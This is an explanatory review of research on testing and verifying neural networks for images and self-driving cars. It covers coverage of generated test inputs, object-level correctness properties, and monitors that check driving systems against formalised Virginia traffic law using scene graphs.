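The reliability of the 42% figure depends on the VAE. Dola and colleagues set its threshold by having it separate handwritten digits from clothing, and house numbers from photographs of objects and animals. It misjudged at most about 1.4% of the images in the first task and 6.2% in the second. Those error rates don't cover the much finer judgement of telling a normal digit from one with a patch missing. Zhang and colleagues also define "invalid" as outside the learned distribution, so their agreement doesn't show whether a person would reject the same images.

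Even after the invalid tests are removed, the remaining ones may not be varied enough. Dwyer had proposed measuring variety against the data distribution, and Dola and colleagues published a method for this in 2023. It filters out invalid inputs, encodes the rest as latent numbers, divides each latent dimension into intervals and counts which combinations of intervals the tests have reached. Latent dimensions tend to capture features such as position or size, so a new combination should mean a new kind of image. Dola and colleagues report that test sets that covered more combinations also contained more inputs that exposed faults.

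A generator for handwritten digits with nine latent dimensions, each divided into 20 intervals, has 20^9, or 512 billion, combinations of intervals, which is too many to check. The tests therefore cover combinations of a few dimensions at a time. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine dimensions and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, so the tests need to cover at most 672,000 combinations, and each test covers 84 of them.

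CIT4DNN, the tool in the 2024 paper by Dola and colleagues, generates tests that reach all the feasible combinations. For ordinary handwritten digits it needed 14,658. It can also aim at a rare shell that contains only about one in 10,000 of the points a generator would normally sample. There it reached every combination in 74 seconds with about 16,000 tests, whereas random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and reached 88% of the combinations. The share of tests that exposed a fault usually rose in the rare shell:

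| Images | Ordinary region | Rare shell |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Airport runways | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated roads | 6.0% | 6.0% |

A "fault" here is a disagreement between two networks trained on the same data, and nobody established which of them was right. Two people might also disagree about a digit that is odd enough. Dola and colleagues checked the realism of their images only in the ordinary region, and they expect that going too far outside it will produce images unlike the training data. The jump for handwritten digits probably mixes real weaknesses with unreadable digits, in unknown proportions. Rarity made no difference on the simulated roads, the case closest to a safety-critical use, but a generator that misses most of the road images is a poor test of whether it matters.

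In his June 2025 keynote at FSE and ISSTA, two software engineering conferences, Dwyer asked for test inputs that are realistic, diverse and controllable. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, March 2025) pursued the first two aims. CIT4DNN offers only limited control. The tester can choose how rare an image should be but not what it shows, because a latent dimension may not match anything a person would name. Testing a rule about pedestrians, for example, requires images that contain pedestrians. In 2021, Toledo and colleagues mentioned a solution, a generator that produces only inputs satisfying the precondition of the property being tested. Dwyer's later work on properties about skin and hair colour needs that kind of control.

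### Inputs outside the distribution

An attacker can choose inputs that a distribution model leaves out. Dwyer's argument allows the reply that the precondition should describe the inputs the system will face. If someone can tamper with the image, the engineer can run DNNF without a generator, over small changes to real images or over all possible images. In that case, DroNet's ten violated properties are a serious finding, but they matter much less if the drone's camera is the only source of images. An engineer who expects normal use and attacks needs to search both with and without a generator.

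The objection about changed conditions is harder to answer, because nobody decides to exclude those conditions. A generator trained on summer roads won't produce images of snow, so neither DFV nor CIT4DNN will show how the network behaves in snow. Dwyer leaves such inputs to be handled by the running system, and the VAE-based detector that filters tests in *Input Distribution Coverage* could in principle recognise them on a vehicle. But generative models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. The 2021 testing paper by Dola and colleagues notes that a VAE trained on photographs of objects and animals can do this with house numbers, and they chose datasets on which the problem doesn't occur. Engineers can't choose the conditions a vehicle will meet, so Dwyer's answer relies on a component with a known weakness.

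The correct label for a generated image may also differ from the one the tester assumes. If a tester moves through latent space from a 4 towards a 9, the correct label changes at some point, and a change in the network's answer there is not an error. Properties like DroNet's avoid this problem because they relate two outputs of the network and need no label, but the engineer still has to get the rule right. DroNet's rule assumes that a drone with a clear path never needs to turn sharply, which could be false on a tight but empty bend.

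## Specifications about objects and scenes, and the monitoring of driving systems

Engineers who verify image networks most often check local robustness, partly because it is easy to specify. They usually set a fixed limit on how much each pixel may change. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) show how few test images this can cover. On a scale from 0 to 1, one test image of a handwritten 1 is 0.53 away from the closest training image. An altered copy of that training image is only 0.2 away from it, and the network classifies the copy as an 8. Any robustness property that holds around the training image must therefore have a limit below 0.2, which is too small to include the test image. Across the whole digit dataset, the neighbourhoods of training images covered 0% of the test images.

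Geng and colleagues propose specifying a class by an activation pattern instead, a set of neurons that most training images of that class switch on or off. They proved that, for certain patterns, the network assigns the correct class to every input that follows the pattern. These patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. The gain is large, but the patterns come from the network under test, so an engineer who wants to check the network against an outside requirement still has to write that requirement. For example, one test image labelled 7 follows the verified pattern for 1, and the proof doesn't show whether the network or the label is wrong.

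### Properties about objects

Local robustness also does not cover many changes that matter on a road. If a truck is dark grey instead of white, each of its pixels may differ by 0.8. A robustness property wide enough to allow that difference at every pixel would also allow images with no truck in them.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, a paper that Dwyer co-wrote, argue that many failures concern objects, while most of the properties that engineers check constrain pixels. They cite fatal crashes that involved a light-coloured truck and a shaded road barrier. They would like an engineer to be able to require, for example, that the steering angle stay the same whatever the colour of the vehicle ahead. Their method turns such a requirement into a correctness problem that existing tools accept:

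1. Find the object. A segmentation network marks which pixels of a photograph x₀ belong to it.
2. Define how the object may change. For colour, the change δ consists of five numbers: the amounts of cyan, magenta, yellow and black in a tint, and the tint's strength. A set Δ limits them, for example to human skin tones.
3. Encode the change as extra layers P in front of the network N. These layers take δ as input, tint the marked pixels and leave the rest of the photograph alone.

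For a classifier, the property is then

for all δ in Δ: N(P(δ)) gives the same class as N(x₀).

The tool searches over five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and every counterexample is a tinted version of a real photograph. The extra layers do a similar job to the decoder in DFV, but an engineer chooses what they vary.

In a feasibility study, Toledo and colleagues tested a network that classifies faces by gender. For each of 8,417 photographs, they generated one property requiring that the answer not depend on skin colour and another requiring the same for hair colour. This took under 30 minutes. Marking the photographs by hand would have taken about 12,600 hours, at the 90 minutes per image that they cite for manual segmentation. Three of the attacks in DNNF then found violations of 437 skin-colour properties (5.2%) and 502 hair-colour properties (6.0%).

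These figures are lower bounds on the number of false properties, since the attacks may have missed some. But the properties allowed hair of any colour, and one of the counterexamples has a green tint, so the hair figure depends on how much green hair the engineer expects among the network's inputs. Each property also applies to only one photograph. It allows a much larger change to that photograph than local robustness does, in one chosen direction, but a proof of it wouldn't cover another person's face.

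Toledo and colleagues did not run a verifier, but their warning about segmentation errors matters most for people who do. Suppose the segmentation network marks only the front half of a truck. A tester may then find a violation with a half-painted truck, and the engineer can recognize the false alarm by looking at the picture. If a verifier proves the property, the proof is about half-painted trucks, and the engineer has a false guarantee about trucks. This mistake is much easier to miss because a proof gives the engineer no counterexample to inspect.

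### The stop-sign objection

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) raise a more basic objection to pixel-level specifications in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. To require that a car slow down at a stop sign, an engineer would have to define in pixels every position, shape and orientation a stop sign could have. Anyone who could do that could program the detector directly and wouldn't need machine learning.

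Xie and colleagues put a second network into the specification. If g is a network trained to recognise stop signs and f is the network that drives, the property is that if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate". This covers all images, whereas the method in *Deeper Notions* covers variations of one photograph. However, the verifier has to analyse both networks together, which makes the size limits worse. It may also return, as a counterexample, an image of static that g misclassifies as a stop sign. Xie and colleagues allow for a further specification network that recognises the data distribution, much as Dwyer's group uses generative models. In the Virginia method, the detector runs once for each photograph before verification starts, so an engineer can inspect the marked region and the verifier never has to analyse the detector.

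Both methods replace the definition of a stop sign with a learned component, whose errors carry over into the result. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic mistakes. The objection succeeds against definitions in pixels but has less force against rules that take objects as given. Traffic law contains many such rules, which regulate how vehicles behave towards each other without describing what a vehicle looks like.

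### Traffic law over scene graphs

Dwyer's group moved to rules of this kind in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023), which they presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. Their method builds a scene graph for each frame of a drive. Queries over the graph produce true-or-false facts, such as whether a stop sign controls the car's lane. Temporal logic formulas combine the facts across frames, with operators for "always", "in the next frame" and "until". Software translates each formula into a small automaton that updates its state with every frame and reports a violation if it reaches a state from which the rule can no longer hold.

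They encoded nine rules from the Virginia driving code. Three of the rules needed a number that the law doesn't give, such as how many seconds a car may take to clear a junction, so they tried three values for each, which made 15 monitors in total. They ran three leading research systems, InterFuser, TCP and LAV, on ten routes in the CARLA driving simulator. They counted at most one violation per monitor on each run and found 188 out of a possible 450. In one case InterFuser failed to follow a bend and drifted into the opposing lane. On 22 of the 30 runs, the car failed to stop for a stop sign.

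Some of the other violations probably result more from how the rules were encoded than from how the systems drove. On every route, all three systems broke a rule against steering right from the rightmost lane outside junctions, and the formula for that rule has no exception for a road that bends right. Another rule forbids stopping without a reason. Toledo and colleagues examined its 17 violations and judged nine of the stops unjustifiable. In four others, the car had stopped for a stationary vehicle more than seven metres ahead, beyond the distance the rule allowed for, and in the last four, a traffic light was just changing from red.

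### One rule from image to verdict

The first language could express that the car is too close to some vehicle in two consecutive frames, but not that it is the same vehicle in both. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025) set out to remove this limitation in *Scene Flow Specifications*. Their example is section 46.2-816 of the Virginia code, under which a driver may not follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable".

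1. In the first image, the monitored car is close behind a van. By the second, it has changed lanes to overtake and is close behind a different car.
2. Each image becomes a graph with nodes for the monitored car, the van, the other car, the lanes and the road. In the first graph, a "too close" edge runs from the monitored car to the van. In the second, it runs to the other car.
3. The older language gives the formula "always not (tooClose and, in the next frame, tooClose)". Since tooClose is true whenever there is any such edge, it is true in both frames.
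4. The old monitor therefore reports a violation, although the car hasn't followed anyone.

Scene Flow, the new language, adds a variable e that stands for one vehicle across frames. The formula becomes "not (tooCloseTo(e) and, in the next frame, tooCloseTo(e))", and in every frame the monitor starts a new check for each vehicle that e could stand for. For the van, tooCloseTo is true in the first frame and false in the second, so the van's check passes. A check for the other car starts in the second frame and can't be decided until the third. If the monitored car had stayed behind the van, the van's check would have failed, and the log would have identified the van.

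The formula still needs a definition of "too close". Under the law, that depends on what is reasonable given speed, traffic and road conditions, while in Scene Flow the program that builds the graph determines it.

Woodlief and colleagues reviewed all 207 sections of the Virginia traffic chapter and judged 114 relevant to a self-driving car. The older language could fully express 87 of them, and Scene Flow can express 110. The remaining four, such as the ban on reckless driving, are too vague to formalise. The 23 additions include many of the rules that keep junctions safe, since a car must keep track of who arrived first to yield properly. The group adapted the 1999 specification patterns to write these rules.

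### What the monitors found

Woodlief and colleagues wrote out eight of the 23 rules and reran the three driving systems on the same kind of routes. They counted violations differently from the older study, which counted only the first violation of each monitor on each route.

| System | Violations by 15 older monitors (maximum 150) | Violations of Scene Flow rules | Of those, failures to yield to an earlier arrival |
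|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 72 | 5 | 4 |
| TCP | 51 | 18 | 16 |
| LAV | 65 | 22 | 14 |

InterFuser has the most violations in the older study and the fewest in the newer one, so a ranking of the systems depends heavily on the choice of rules. The systems' developers hadn't designed them to meet these rules, and the simulator's leaderboard didn't score them on compliance.

The 34 failures to yield are the main finding, but the same rule performed poorly in another part of the study, where Woodlief and colleagues ran the monitors on three recorded scenarios in which they expected no violations. The rule produced four violation reports, all about other road users. In three, a vehicle had stopped several metres short of the line, so the monitor didn't count it as having arrived at the junction. In the fourth, an ambulance went ahead of the monitored car, as another Virginia rule entitles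 it to do. The paper doesn't break down the 34 failures in this way, and some of them may have similar explanations.

Two of the remaining 11 violations concern passing a bicycle. No system broke this rule at the distance based on the legal minimum of three feet, so the researchers raised the required distance to seven metres to demonstrate the monitor. These two violations aren't evidence of bad driving.

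Speed is another limit. Naively checking one three-variable rule for every possible combination of vehicles would have required about 10^28,000 automata. The group reduced this to about 10^8 by postponing the choice of vehicle until it makes a difference, among other optimisations. With the rules running in parallel and only the monitored car checked, 99.63% of frames were evaluated within half a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres. The slowest frame took 13.46 seconds, in which the same car would travel about 190 metres. Evaluation time grows with the number of objects in the scene, so the monitor is most likely to fall behind at a busy junction, where an engineer would most want its answer. These times exclude building the graph, which took 288 milliseconds on average in the older study.

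### From the simulator to a camera

In both driving studies, the graphs came from the simulator's own records, through a tool the group describes in *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues). The monitor therefore always had the correct position and identity of every vehicle. This let the researchers evaluate the specification language separately from perception, but it left perception, the hardest step between image and verdict, untested.

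*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues at McMaster University, 2026) reuses much of the Scene Flow pipeline to search 850 real driving logs, each 15 seconds long, for particular situations. The group's experience shows what a monitor on a real car would need. The open-source program they used to build graphs from camera images assumes that every road has three lanes and that the camera car is always in the middle one. A monitor that relied on those graphs couldn't detect that the car had drifted out of its lane. The program also gives objects new labels from frame to frame, which removes the information that Scene Flow adds.

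Ramdhan and colleagues fixed this with object tracking, detailed maps and the position data that came with the recordings. With these additions, they report high accuracy and trace most of the remaining errors to tracking. This is encouraging for scene graphs as a representation, but a car on the road has no annotated recording and would have to estimate those positions itself.

Dependence on perception also limits how well monitoring can handle the off-distribution inputs that Dwyer leaves to the running system. If mud on the lens hides a pedestrian, the scene graph may show an empty road, and the monitor will report that the car is obeying the rules. Xie and colleagues' advice about specification networks seems right here too, since a monitor is more useful if its perception doesn't share the driving system's weaknesses.

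Other groups use scene graphs but object to parts of the method. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) call scene graphs the predominant model of driving environments, but simplify them to a grid of cells so that a model checker can search possible manoeuvres. In *Abstract Scene Graphs*, Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) object that developers need extra expertise to write rules in the Virginia group's textual language and may introduce errors. The rule about steering right may be an example. They propose drawing each rule as a graph, which more people could read and discuss. Their monitor must then find the drawn graph inside the observed one, which is an NP-complete problem, and they concede that this limits its use in a moving car.

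### Which scenes the tests have covered

A monitor checks only the runs it observes. If none of the ten routes includes an emergency vehicle, a clean record on the rule about yielding to one is no evidence that the system follows it. Dwyer, Woodlief, Toledo and Elbaum addressed this in 2024 with S3C, which uses scene graphs to measure how many kinds of scene a set of test images covers. S3C continues the earlier coverage work, which used generative models, but its categories are readable by people. A person could see, for example, that the test set has no scene with a cyclist in the next lane.

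In simulation, S3C separated the classes of inputs that cause failures better than existing techniques. On open datasets of real images, the group found both promise and shortcomings. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), from another group, applies a similar idea to simulated and real traffic. It compares each scene with hand-drawn graphs of common situations and uses a trained network to place similar scenes near each other.

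### From detecting violations to preventing them

The monitor reports a violation, such as entering the opposing lane, only after it has happened. As a partial remedy, Woodlief and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, such as keeping 25 centimetres away from that lane, so that a violation leaves time to react. The monitor can also watch other drivers, and the car could slow down if the monitor detects another vehicle taking its turn early. In the experiments, though, the monitors' reports did not affect how the cars drove.

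Predicting violations would allow more time to respond. Dwyer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two relevant grants, "Predictive Failure Avoidance", which ran from 2019 to 2021, and a later Air Force project on predicting violations of human-machine interaction properties and adapting to them. Training could also build the rules into the network. A $600,000 Army grant to Dwyer and Elbaum, "Training Neural Networks to Conform to Scene Flow Specifications", runs until March 2027. In the doctoral dissertation *SD4AS*, Toledo (2025) aims to use scene graphs throughout development and on the road, where they would also help correct the car in real time. Elbaum was the dissertation's advisor, and Dwyer was on the committee.

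A monitor's mistakes can do more harm when it can correct the car's driving. If the monitor only logs problems, a false report that the car has stopped without reason wastes an engineer's time. If it can act on that report, it may push the car towards the stationary vehicle the car had stopped for.

Evidence from monitors and tests could also support certification, where a developer must persuade an outside authority that a system is safe. Dwyer and Elbaum worked on this from 2020 to 2024 under a $1.83 million contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency, through Lockheed Martin. The project was called CertGATE, short for "Certification from Generation of Automated Test Evidence".
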